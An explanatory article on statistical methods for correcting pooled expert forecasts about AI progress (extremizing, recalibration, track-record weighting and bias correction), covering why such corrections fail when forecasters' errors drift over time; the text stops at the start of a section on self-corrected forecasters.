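# Correcting pooled expert forecasts about AI when the forecasters' errors change over time

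## Pooled forecasts, their errors and why the errors change

A pooled forecast is a single forecast that combines many people's forecasts, usually by taking their median or average. Nobody has a dependable formula for when AI systems will reach a particular ability or how dangerous they will be when they do, so the combined judgement of people who follow the field is often the best evidence available. Some of the group's errors recur, and the obvious correction is to work out how far the group usually misses and adjust its next forecast by that much. But forecasters notice their mistakes too, and if they have already corrected them, the adjustment introduces a new error.

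### Who forecasts AI, and in what form

Some of the forecasts come from surveys of researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led one large survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and her colleagues fitted probability curves to 1,714 answers, and the pooled curve reached 50% in 2047. In the 2022 round, it had reached 50% in 2060.

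Most survey respondents answer once, whereas panel members answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a public platform that takes the median of users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. In a prediction market, the pooled forecast is the market price. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

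All these people give their answers as probabilities, dates or quantities, and one round of LEAP, from April and May 2026, contains all three. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median expert also guessed that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours.

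We can soon check forecasts about 2026 but not those about 2050. Corrections are based on resolved questions, whose answers are now known, but the questions people care about most have not resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that experts have no track record on the arrival of general AI, however well they know AI systems.

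### What pooling cancels and what it leaves

Take a panel whose members each name the year in which some milestone will arrive. Say that everybody leans six years late, perhaps because they all read the same cautious literature. On top of that each person has a private error, unrelated to anyone else's, with a standard deviation of ten years. If b is the shared error and s the spread of the private ones, the average of n people's answers has an expected squared error of

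b² + s²/n

One person typically misses by about 11.7 years (the square root of 36 + 100). An average of 25 people misses by about 6.3 years, and an average of a thousand by just over 6.0. The extra 975 people barely reduce the error because the private errors have already mostly cancelled, and averaging doesn't remove the shared error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same curve, with the error of the average falling along a hyperbola towards the bias of the population as more people join.

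Real crowds share errors. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested whether a set of unbiased forecasters could plausibly have produced economists' collective forecasts, and found that 85% of those forecasts would have been improbable (p < 0.05) if the forecasters were unbiased. One cause is common evidence. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) addresses the case where judges rely on the same information and therefore err together, an error that stays the same size as the crowd grows. *Kairosis* (2024) argues that forecasters on Metaculus all draw on parts of one inconclusive body of public data, which limits what any method of combining their forecasts can achieve. Metaculus notes in its *FAQ* that individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

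### Calibration, the Brier score and log odds

Finding a shared error in probabilities takes some care, because a single outcome almost never proves a probability wrong. An event given a 70% chance can fail to happen even if the forecast was sound.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a forecaster gave 70% to forty events and 28 of them happened, she was calibrated at 70%. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

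The Brier score also depends on how much the forecaster knows. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who said 0.5 and 0.7 for two events that both happened. The squared gaps are 0.25 and 0.09, so the score is 0.17. A forecaster who says 50% for every event always scores 0.25, while the Metaculus community scored 0.108 on the questions that resolved in 2021.

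Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, contrasts this with a naive rule that scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% does better by claiming 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same exaggeration worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. So a forecaster who wants a good score, and who knows that she tends to be too timid or too slow, has good reason to correct this herself.

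Most corrections of probabilities work on log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 90%. Log odds are useful because evidence adds up on this scale. In Neyman's example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. The log odds of having the disease start at −6.9, and a positive test adds 2.3 (the logarithm of ten), which gives −4.6, or a probability of about 1%.

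### Underconfidence and directional bias

A group is underconfident when its probabilities lie too close to the middle, so that likely events happen more often than stated and unlikely ones less often. A group has a directional bias when it errs steadily one way, for instance by expecting AI progress to be slower than it is. Either can occur without the other, and part of the record can make them look identical. Here are two invented crowds, each of which gave 70% to a hundred events and 30% to another hundred:

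| Stated probability | Crowd A: share that happened | Crowd B: share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 85% |
| 30% | 15% | 50% |

Crowd A is underconfident but has no directional bias. It expected 100 events in total, and 100 occurred. Crowd B also expected 100, but 135 occurred. Its forecasts are too low by nearly the same amount in both rows on the log odds scale, so it has directional bias without underconfidence. Anyone who looked only at the 70% questions couldn't tell the crowds apart.

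The right correction depends on which error a crowd makes. Moving both crowds' answers away from 50%, from 70% to 85% and from 30% to 15%, improves crowd A's Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13. It worsens crowd B's from 0.22 to 0.25, the score crowd B would get by answering 50% to every question. Raising both crowds' answers instead, from 70% to 85% and from 30% to 50%, improves crowd B's score from 0.22 to 0.19 but worsens crowd A's from 0.15 to 0.19.

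Satopää and colleagues make the same separation on a calibration plot, which charts stated probabilities against observed frequencies. Bias shifts the points up or down and random noise rotates them, so a full recalibration needs an intercept for the shift and a slope for the rotation. Satopää and colleagues also rephrased their questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, because a crowd that underrates change will give probabilities that are too low for "Will a model pass this test by June?" and too high for "Will the test survive until June?"

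Pooling can itself make probabilities underconfident. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a random error near either end has more room to move a forecast towards 50% than away from it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes part of the pull towards 50% to this effect and notes that the median avoids it. Satopää and colleagues measured the effect of averaging untrained forecasters' probabilities for geopolitical questions thirty days before they resolved. Noise reduction improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02.

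The deeper reason is that knowledge is scattered among the experts, which Neyman explains with a coin. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted, and every weighting is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the two heads together justify a forecast of 3/4, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3. How underconfident a pool is therefore depends on how much its members' evidence overlaps, which outsiders rarely know. The average can also be too extreme, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) deals with such cases.

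### Three corrections and the assumption under them

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from a middle point and towards 0% or 100%. Track-record weighting gives more weight to the forecasters who were more accurate on resolved questions. Bias correction estimates the group's average past error and subtracts it from new forecasts.

In practice, all of these methods use past errors to predict future ones. Weighting and bias correction clearly do. Extremizing does too, because how far to extremize has to be estimated from old questions, and the amount that suited one group of forecasters may not suit the next.

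Tests of the corrections don't always check this assumption. Satopää and colleagues, using data from a four-year series of forecasting tournaments, held out one question at a time and fitted weights and recalibrations to all the others. This method makes sensible use of scarce data, but it fits the corrections to questions from both before and after the held-out one, so it can't show whether errors persist from one year to the next.

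A group's bias may change in size or direction over time for at least four reasons. Such a change is called drift, and its most troublesome source is that forecasters learn. Metaculus scores its users and presents the scores as feedback on where they can improve. In the tournaments, training in probabilistic reasoning made individuals more accurate, so habits of judgement do change. Questions that resolve quickly and often give forecasters the most feedback and analysts the best record for estimating a correction, so the errors that analysts can measure best are also the ones forecasters are more likely to have seen.

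A pooled forecast can also change when no forecaster changes their mind. Metaculus illustrates its median with three users whose forecasts stay fixed, Alex at 80%, Bailey at 60% and Cedar at 20%. The median is 70% with only Alex and Bailey, falls to 60% when Cedar joins, and falls to 50% when Bailey withdraws. An error estimated for Alex and Bailey is little guide to the error of Alex and Cedar. Following the same people helps separate changes of mind from changes of membership. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a survey from 2019, compared researchers who had answered an earlier survey with newly contacted ones. The date by which the returning group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. The newcomers' views resembled those in the original survey. LEAP had a larger returning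 group, with 264 of its experts and superforecasters answering the same question about AI's impact nine months apart. Their estimates rose, which a change of membership can't explain.

Errors also change because the questions change. Wording alone can greatly alter a forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the same researchers gave 2047 for machines that outdo humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Neither date has been tested, but they can't both carry the same bias, and a correction learned on one phrasing may not apply to the other. Many short-range questions concern scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. By the time a group has a track record on one test, the current questions are about its replacement.

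Finally, forecasters' errors can change because AI progress speeds up or slows down, even if their habits stay the same. Suppose a panel always assumes that the length of task an AI can handle doubles every seven months, and for a while it does. The panel's forecasts are accurate and need no correction. If the doubling time then falls to four months, its forecasts for a year ahead are too low by a factor of about 2.4. If progress later slows, any correction fitted to the faster period will make the forecasts too high. Something like this speed-up happened during LEAP's 2026 round. When the round opened on 20 April, the evaluator METR's record for the length of tasks completed with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already within the range of the medians that the three groups on LEAP's panel gave for the end of December.

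When forecasters learn from their past errors, correcting their pooled forecast can make it worse. Suppose a panel has been placing milestones five years too late, and its members read about this and move all their dates five years earlier. An analyst who knows the old record and subtracts another five years turns a good forecast into one that is five years too early. To an outsider, this double correction looks like careful use of evidence. Whether a correction helps depends on how much of the old error remains when it is applied, and that can't be determined from the old record alone.

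## Theory: three ways to correct a pooled forecast

If a group's errors stayed the same from year to year, an analyst could correct its forecasts with a few numbers estimated from resolved questions. Extremizing takes one number, or two if the middle point isn't obvious. Bias correction also takes one or two, and track-record weighting takes one for each forecaster. Even then, a short record gives rough estimates, and a correction based on a rough estimate can do more harm than the error it was meant to fix.

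### Extremizing

To extremize a pool, an analyst converts each forecast to log odds, averages them, multiplies the average by a factor d and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected log odds = d × average log odds

A pooled forecast of 70% has log odds of 0.85. Multiplying by d = 1.73 gives 1.47, a probability of about 81%. The same factor moves 90% to 98% and 30% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. If d is 1, every forecast stays the same.

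Multiplying the average log odds by d makes sense because independent evidence adds up on the log odds scale. For example, ten forecasters might all start at 50%, and each might then find a piece of evidence that is independent of the others' given the outcome, and move to 60%. Someone who had all ten pieces would add up the ten shifts in log odds, and the sum is ten times the average. So the right d is 10, and the right pooled forecast is about 98%. If all ten had instead read the same article, there would be only one shift to count, so d should be 1 and the pooled forecast should stay at 60%.

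Neyman's coin lies between these cases. Every weighting of the coin was equally likely at the start, so the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h+1)/(n+2). Two experts who each saw a different flip land heads should therefore each say 2/3, but together they should say 3/4. This raises the log odds from 0.69 to 1.10, so d is about 1.58. It is less than 2 because the first head makes a coin weighted towards heads more likely, so the second head is less surprising. If both experts saw the same flip, d is 1.

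The value of d depends on more than whether the experts saw the same things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two experts must judge whether a coin drawn at random has two heads. Each sees one flip of it land heads and correctly says 2/3. If they saw different flips, the right pooled forecast is 4/5, and d is 2. Two reports of 2/3 can justify 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on what the experts saw and how it bears on the question.

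In theory, though, some extremizing is nearly always right. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of different, individually calibrated forecasts is underconfident. Well-informed forecasts vary a lot from question to question because the forecaster knows enough to tell the questions apart. A forecast that used everything the group knew would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable member's forecasts. An average can't, because averaging smooths out variation. The same goes for the median.

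How much to extremize depends heavily on information overlap, the extent to which forecasters rely on the same evidence. Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters predicting a quantity. When the forecasters shared no information, the best extremizing factor was 5.0, and fitting it along with weights cut the average squared error from 0.72 for the plain average to 0.20. When they shared most of their information, the best factor was 1.3, and the error fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

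The model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* yields a formula for equally informed experts. If the information of any two of them has correlation ρ, the pool of n experts should move away from the base rate by a factor of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

on the scale of the underlying information, before the analyst turns it back into a probability. Ten experts with unrelated information need a factor of 10. With a correlation of 0.5 they need 1.8, and a hundred such experts need only 2.0. So a large crowd is no reason for a large d if its members share their sources, as people who forecast AI largely do.

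### Choosing a factor without knowing the overlap

Outsiders rarely know the correlation. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that works without that knowledge. The analyst first picks a pooling method, and an adversary then picks the pattern of information among the experts that makes that method perform worst. The adversary is limited to patterns in which, roughly, each expert's information is worth less the more the others already know. Without some such limit no method works, because two experts might each hold information that is useless without the other's.

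They measured success by comparison with someone who holds all the experts' information. That person improves on the base rate by some amount, and the method's score is the share of this improvement that it achieves. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees a share of 0.50, averaging them guarantees 0.71, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 0.76. With seven experts the guarantees are 0.14, 0.25 and 0.31. The factor behind the extremized figures is

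d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

which gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. As n grows it approaches √3, or about 1.73, which is where that number comes from.

The factor levels off because it is a compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden also compare two extreme cases, one in which each expert holds a separate part of the answer and one in which all of them hold the same information. For ten experts, these are the shares of the possible improvement that different factors achieve:

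| Factor d | Separate information | Identical information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1.62 (from the formula) | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1.82 (best for the worse of the two cases) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −80 |

A negative share means that the analyst would have done better to ignore the experts and report the base rate. Extremizing too much does more harm than extremizing too little. An analyst who doesn't extremize the pooled forecast of ten independent experts loses most of what the experts could have contributed, but one who multiplies ten copies of the same opinion by ten gets an absurdly extreme forecast.

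The theorem behind these factors concerns averages of expected values. A probability is the expected value of an outcome scored 0 or 1, so strictly the theorem supports moving the average probability along the ordinary probability scale. From a middle point of 50%, a factor of 1.73 then moves 70% to 85%, but it moves 90% to 119%, which is impossible. People apply the factor to log odds instead because that keeps every answer between 0% and 100%, but the proof doesn't cover that use. A worst-case factor also isn't the best guess for a particular group, so an analyst who knows something about the overlap, or has a good record to fit d to, should use that instead.

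The factor also depends on how the analyst pooled the forecasts. Random error pulls average probabilities towards 50%, but it does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* notes that scattered information affects all three. A d fitted to average probabilities will therefore tend to be too large for medians.

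### The middle point

So far the middle has been 50%, where log odds are 0. More generally, with L₀ for the log odds of the middle point and L for the average log odds of the group,

corrected log odds = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

Satopää and Ungar illustrate the choice of L₀ with a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give an average of 30% for rain tomorrow, they have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, and combining their evidence should raise the forecast further. With d = 1.73, extremizing away from 20% raises the pooled forecast to 39%, while extremizing away from 50% lowers it to 19%.

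Each forecaster starts from what everybody knows, here that it rains one day in five, and adds her own evidence. Summing the log odds of n forecasters counts the shared information n times instead of once, so the analyst has to subtract its log odds n − 1 times. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the one people would make from the shared prior information alone.

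Weather records provide a starting point for rain forecasts, but the right starting point for AI forecasts is much less clear. An analyst could use the share of similar questions that resolved "yes", but that depends on what counts as similar and on how the question writers phrased them. The analyst could also use the group's own earlier forecast on the same question, so that the correction amplifies only what the group has learned since. Neither is obviously right for a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, where there is no record of similar cases.

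An error in the middle point carries over into the corrected forecast, multiplied by d − 1. In the rain example, the middle points of 50% and 20% differ by 1.39 in log odds, so at d = 1.73 the two corrected forecasts differ by 1.01. The choice of middle point matters more as d increases and has no effect at d = 1.

### When the pool should move towards the middle

Shared evidence can make even the plain average too extreme. In an example from *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, two experts predict whether the next borrower will default. Before seeing any loans, they consider every default rate equally likely. Each expert then sees one loan that the other doesn't, and both see a third.

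Suppose the first expert reports 3/4. By the same rule as for the coin, she must have seen two defaults, so the shared loan defaulted. The second expert reports 1/2, so he has seen one default and one repayment. Since the shared loan defaulted, his private loan must have been repaid. Together they have seen three loans and two defaults, so the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average of their reports is 62.5%, which is further from 50% because the shared default is in both reports and so gets too much weight.

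If the second expert had also reported 3/4, that would mean all three loans had defaulted. The right forecast would then be 4/5, more extreme than the average of 3/4. So forecasts from the same two experts, with the same amount of overlap in their evidence, can need extremizing on one question and the opposite on another. An analyst who uses a single d for all questions can at best be right on average. Disagreement is a useful hint, because experts who agree based on partly separate evidence justify more confidence than experts who split, but the analyst needs some idea of what evidence they share to use that hint.

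### Recalibration: a slope and an intercept

Extremizing away from 50% treats high and low probabilities alike, so it can't repair a crowd that leans one way. Recalibration adds a shift:

corrected log odds = a × (pooled log odds) + b

This is the linear log-odds function, which machine-learning engineers call Platt scaling. The slope a corrects forecasts that are too close to 50% (a above 1) or too far from it (a below 1), and the intercept b corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

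The invented crowd A, which was underconfident, needs a slope of 2.05 and an intercept of 0 to correct its past forecasts. Crowd B, which had a directional bias, needs a slope of 1.02 and an intercept of 0.87. The fitted slope and intercept distinguish underconfidence from directional bias, provided the record includes forecasts both above and below 50%.

When the slope a differs from 1, recalibration and extremizing away from a chosen middle point L₀ are the same operation, with b = (1 − a)L₀. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) derive a version of this connection in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built from language models. An analyst who fits a and b to past questions can use the formula to calculate the implied middle point and check whether it makes sense.

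To fit the slope and intercept, the analyst finds the values that would have given the best score on resolved questions. This is usually the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Each yes-or-no outcome carries little information, so the estimates can be far off even with many questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd has answered a hundred unrelated questions, half at 70% and half at 30%. The fitted slope will vary around 1 with a standard error of about 0.26, and the intercept around 0 with a standard error of about 0.22, by chance alone. A fitted slope of 1.4 would not be unusual for this crowd, though it would look like underconfidence. Questions about AI are also often related. One strong new model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once, so a hundred related questions may carry only as much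 information as twenty or thirty unrelated ones.

This is a reason to keep the formula simple and to borrow data from related questions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits a slope and intercept for each type of question, then pulls them towards a fit on all questions. The type's own fit gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions of that type, so the weight is one sixth with 10 resolved questions and one half with 50. The paper uses only outcomes known before each forecast, so the test resembles real use. On 4,974 questions, replacing the straight line with a curve that could take any rising shape barely changed the Brier score, from 0.0757 to 0.0756. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead fits one slope for all sources of questions and a separate shift for each source, with a penalty on large shifts.

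Forecasts by language models show that a correction fitted to one group of forecasters can work poorly for another. Alur and colleagues report that the models hedge towards 50%, often giving something like 60% to an event that deserves 85%, so their correction moves forecasts away from 50%. But the debating AI agents in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". On one set of questions the best fit had a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −0.51, which turns a forecast of 70% into 49%. The fitted numbers differed substantially on a second set. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied an AI ensemble's log odds by √3, without fitting that number to data, and the ensemble's Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. All three papers used similar AI technology and similar kinds of questions, and human panels differ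 from one another at least as much as these AI systems do.

### Correcting the people or correcting the pool

An analyst can recalibrate each person and then combine the results, or combine first and recalibrate the pool. If everyone gets the same slope and intercept and the analyst averages log odds, the order makes no difference, because the average of a straight-line function is the function of the average. Otherwise it can matter a lot. Two forecasters say 50% and 90%, and the slope is 2:

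- Averaging the probabilities gives 70%, and recalibrating that gives 84%.
- Recalibrating first leaves the 50% alone and turns the 90% into 99%, and averaging these probabilities gives 74%.
- Averaging log odds gives 90%, whether the analyst recalibrates before or after.

Even if the second route made each forecaster perfectly calibrated, averaging their probabilities would make the pooled forecast underconfident, as Satopää and Ungar's theorem predicts. An analyst who corrects individuals should therefore either combine the corrected forecasts in log odds and check how much further extremizing the result needs, or average them and then correct the pool as well.

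The argument for correcting individuals first is that individuals and pools can err in opposite directions. Suppose each member of a panel says 90% when they should say 80%, which takes a slope of 0.63 to correct. Suppose also that their evidence is separate enough that the pool of corrected forecasts needs a factor of about 1.58. The two corrections cancel, so the uncorrected pool looks perfectly calibrated, and a fit to the pool alone would show no need for correction. This works as long as both errors last. If the members stopped being overconfident, the pool would become underconfident even though no one's judgement had got worse.

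Estimating personal slopes requires many resolved questions per person, and most panel members have answered few. Hierarchical models therefore treat each person's slope and intercept as a draw from the group's distribution. Someone with two resolved questions gets nearly the group's average correction, while someone with two hundred gets mostly her own. Correcting only the pooled forecast needs far less data, which is usually the deciding factor for expert surveys, where many respondents answer once.

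Recalibrating one good forecaster rarely substitutes for having several. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared language models, each recalibrated individually on earlier questions, with pairs of models combined by a learned weighting. The best recalibrated single model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 groups of comparisons. Recalibration can only stretch and shift a forecaster's existing predictions, while a second forecaster may add new information.

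### Track-record weighting

A weighted pool multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results, with the weights adding up to 1. If the forecasters are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, each forecaster's weight should be proportional to one over the variance of their errors. A forecaster whose errors have half the variance of another's gets twice the weight.

Forecasters' errors are usually related, and then the best weights depend on the relations too. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work on the subject, give the general formula, which goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969 and its extension in 1974:

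w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, and 1 is a column of ones. The formula can give a forecaster a negative weight. For example, if one forecaster's errors have variance 1, another's have variance 2, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.18 and −0.18. The worse forecaster's weight is negative because subtracting a little of her forecast removes some of their shared error from the better forecast.

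The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method for panels of experts who have no common track record. Before the real questions, the panel's organizer asks the experts questions from their field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, typically with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. A calibration score measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if those percentages were right. An expert whose ranges contain the truth for only four questions out of ten scores very badly, since a calibrated expert would do that poorly on only about one panel in seven thousand. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts don't gain by making them very wide. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration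 score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

For AI, the weak point of Cooke's method is the choice of test questions. Its weights suit the real questions only if skill on the test questions predicts skill on the real ones. Knowing last year's benchmark scores or the size of training runs is some evidence of expertise, but it may not help much in identifying who can judge when AI will automate research.

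David Budescu and Eva Chen weight people by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. For each resolved question, the analyst scores the crowd's average forecast with and without each person. The difference, averaged over questions, is that person's contribution. People with negative contributions drop out, and the others get weight in proportion to their contributions. This rewards being right when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 0 and three people say 4, 4 and −6. Their average is off by only 0.7. Without the third person it would be off by 4, so he contributes most, although he is the least accurate of the three and would get the least weight if people were weighted by accuracy.

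The example also shows that the method can give one person too much weight. His contribution is so much larger than the others' that he would get 93% of the weight, and the pooled forecast would be −5.3. Measuring what one person adds to an equally weighted crowd doesn't give the best weights once everybody's weight changes. The problem is smaller in a large crowd with varied errors, and Budescu and Chen designed the method for crowds.

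### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Weighting forecasters by their track records does surprisingly badly. Wang and colleagues describe the literature as unanimous that simple ways of combining forecasts are hard to beat, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. A short calculation explains most of it.

Two unbiased forecasters have unrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the pooled forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. So knowing the forecasters' abilities perfectly would reduce the expected squared error by only 4%.

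In practice the analyst has to estimate the variances from past errors. With a weight of w on the better forecaster, the expected squared error is

0.6 + 2.5 × (w − 0.6)²

Equal weights are off by 0.1, which adds 0.025 to the expected error and brings it to 0.625. An estimated weight averages 0.6, the correct value, or nearly so, but it varies with the sample. After ten resolved questions it varies by about 0.15, which adds 0.054 and brings the expected error to 0.65, worse than with equal weights. The two methods break even at a little over twenty questions, and with a hundred the estimated weights bring the error down to 0.61, slightly better than equal weights. If the two forecasters were equally good, estimated weights would do worse than equal weights however long the record was.

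Estimation gets harder with more forecasters, because the general formula needs 55 variances and covariances for a panel of ten and 5,050 for a panel of a hundred. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes theoretical work showing that the estimated "optimal" weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts Smith and Wallis's explanation that when the true best weights are close to equal, estimating them can improve the forecast only a little but can make it considerably worse.

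The best weights are close to equal when forecasters are of similar quality and no forecaster differs much more from the rest than the others do. Forecasters who have lasted long enough to have a record, or whom somebody chose for a panel, tend to be of similar quality, but they may still differ from each other to different degrees. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if all forecasters are equally accurate on average, the best fixed weights are those that maximize the expected disagreement within the pool. For example, a panel of nine people from one research group and one outsider should give the outsider more than a tenth of the weight, even if all ten have the same record.

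An analyst may struggle to tell whether the weights are helping. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that the standard tests for comparing the accuracy of two forecasts can't reliably detect a difference between estimated and equal weights, because the variability of the underlying forecasts obscures it. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the weights are useless.

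One compromise between estimated and equal weights is to set the weight halfway between the estimate and one half. In the two-person example with ten resolved questions, this lowers the expected error to about 0.62, slightly better than equal weights. Another is to drop forecasters who are clearly bad and weight the rest equally, which uses the record without relying on its details. Weighting helps most when forecasters differ widely in skill and have long records. The experts who answer surveys about AI rarely have long records, so their answers are poorly suited to it.

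### Bias correction

The simplest form of bias correction shifts a new forecast by the average past error. Suppose a panel predicts the year-end score, out of 100, of the best AI model on some benchmark. On four earlier benchmarks it predicted 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the models scored 48, 62, 71 and 83. Its predictions were too low by 8, 12, 11 and 13 points, an average of 11. If it now predicts 80, the corrected forecast is 91.

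The econometrician Henri Theil proposed a more general form, in which the analyst fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes and reads the corrected forecast off the line:

corrected forecast = α + β × forecast

For the four benchmarks the line is 3.3 + 1.14 × forecast, so a prediction of 80 becomes 94.5. Theil also split the average squared error into parts due to the average miss, the wrong slope, and scatter that no straight line can remove. Here those parts are 121, 2.5 and 1, out of a total of 124.5. Adding 11 points to each forecast therefore gives nearly all the benefit on the old benchmarks. Correcting the slope as well raises the new forecast by another 3.5 points, because 80 lies outside the range of earlier forecasts, but four data points are weak evidence for those extra points.

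Theil's line is also a form of extremizing. Satopää and Ungar extremize a pooled forecast of a quantity by multiplying its distance from a pivot by a factor, and they fit the factor and the pivot by least squares. Like Theil's method, this amounts to fitting a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes. They justify it by assuming that the pooled forecast's underconfidence is likely to remain stable across similar problems.

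The scale on which the analyst measures the errors matters as much as the method. If the panel had predicted 90, adding 11 would have given 101 out of 100. Converting scores to log odds first prevents this. When a quantity grows by doubling, the errors tend to grow with it. If a panel predicted that AI systems would complete tasks of 1, 2 and 4 hours in three successive years, and the true figures were 1.5, 3.2 and 6, the average miss is 1.2 hours. Adding that to a new forecast of 10 hours gives 11.2. But each year the true figure was 1.5 to 1.6 times the forecast, and the average ratio suggests 15.3 hours. The analyst can make that correction by working with logarithms, which turn a constant ratio into a constant difference.

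Subtracting an estimated bias from a forecast lowers the expected squared error only if the true bias is larger than the typical error in the estimate. If forecast errors scatter around the bias with standard deviation s and the record holds m independent outcomes, that typical error is about s/√m. For example, if a panel's errors have a standard deviation of 6 years and four milestones have resolved, the correction helps only if the bias is more than 3 years.

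Forecasts of dates raise two problems of their own. Suppose a panel in 2020 predicted three milestones for 2027, 2026 and 2030, and they arrived in 2023, 2024 and 2024. The predictions were 4, 2 and 6 years too late, an average of 4. If the panel now, in 2026, predicts another milestone for 2040, subtracting the average error gives 2036. But the same subtraction turns a prediction of 2028 into 2024, which has already passed. Comparing waiting times makes more sense. The three milestones took 11 years in total where the panel had expected 23, or 48% as long. Applying that ratio to the 14 years between 2026 and 2040 gives a date of about 2033, three years earlier than subtraction does. Three data points are too few to show which correction is right.

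The other problem is more serious because it biases the record. Only milestones that have arrived have a known error, and those are disproportionately the ones that came early. Suppose the 2020 panel had also predicted two more milestones for 2024, and neither has arrived by the end of 2026. The panel was at least 3 years too early on both. Counting them lowers the average lateness from 4 years to at most 1.2, and the average will keep falling until they arrive. An analyst who leaves them out will conclude that the panel's dates are much too late and will move its other dates too far toward the present.

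Asking for the probability that each milestone arrives by a fixed date largely avoids this. If that date is the end of 2026, all five questions resolve on the same day, and the two milestones not reached by then count as "no". The analyst can then estimate the panel's bias as an intercept in log odds. However, five yes-or-no answers provide much less information about the size of the bias than five dates would.

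## Theory: what happens when forecasters have already corrected themselves

Suppose an analyst knows that a panel's dates used to be exactly ten years too late on average. A small illustrative model shows how much subtracting those ten years helps once the panel has corrected part of the error itself. The model doesn't describe any real panel, and at first it ignores luck.

### The one-half threshold

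Call the past bias B, and let s be the share of it that the forecasters have since removed. (From here on, σ stands for a standard deviation.) Then

bias if the analyst leaves the forecast alone = (1 − s)B

bias if she subtracts B = −sB

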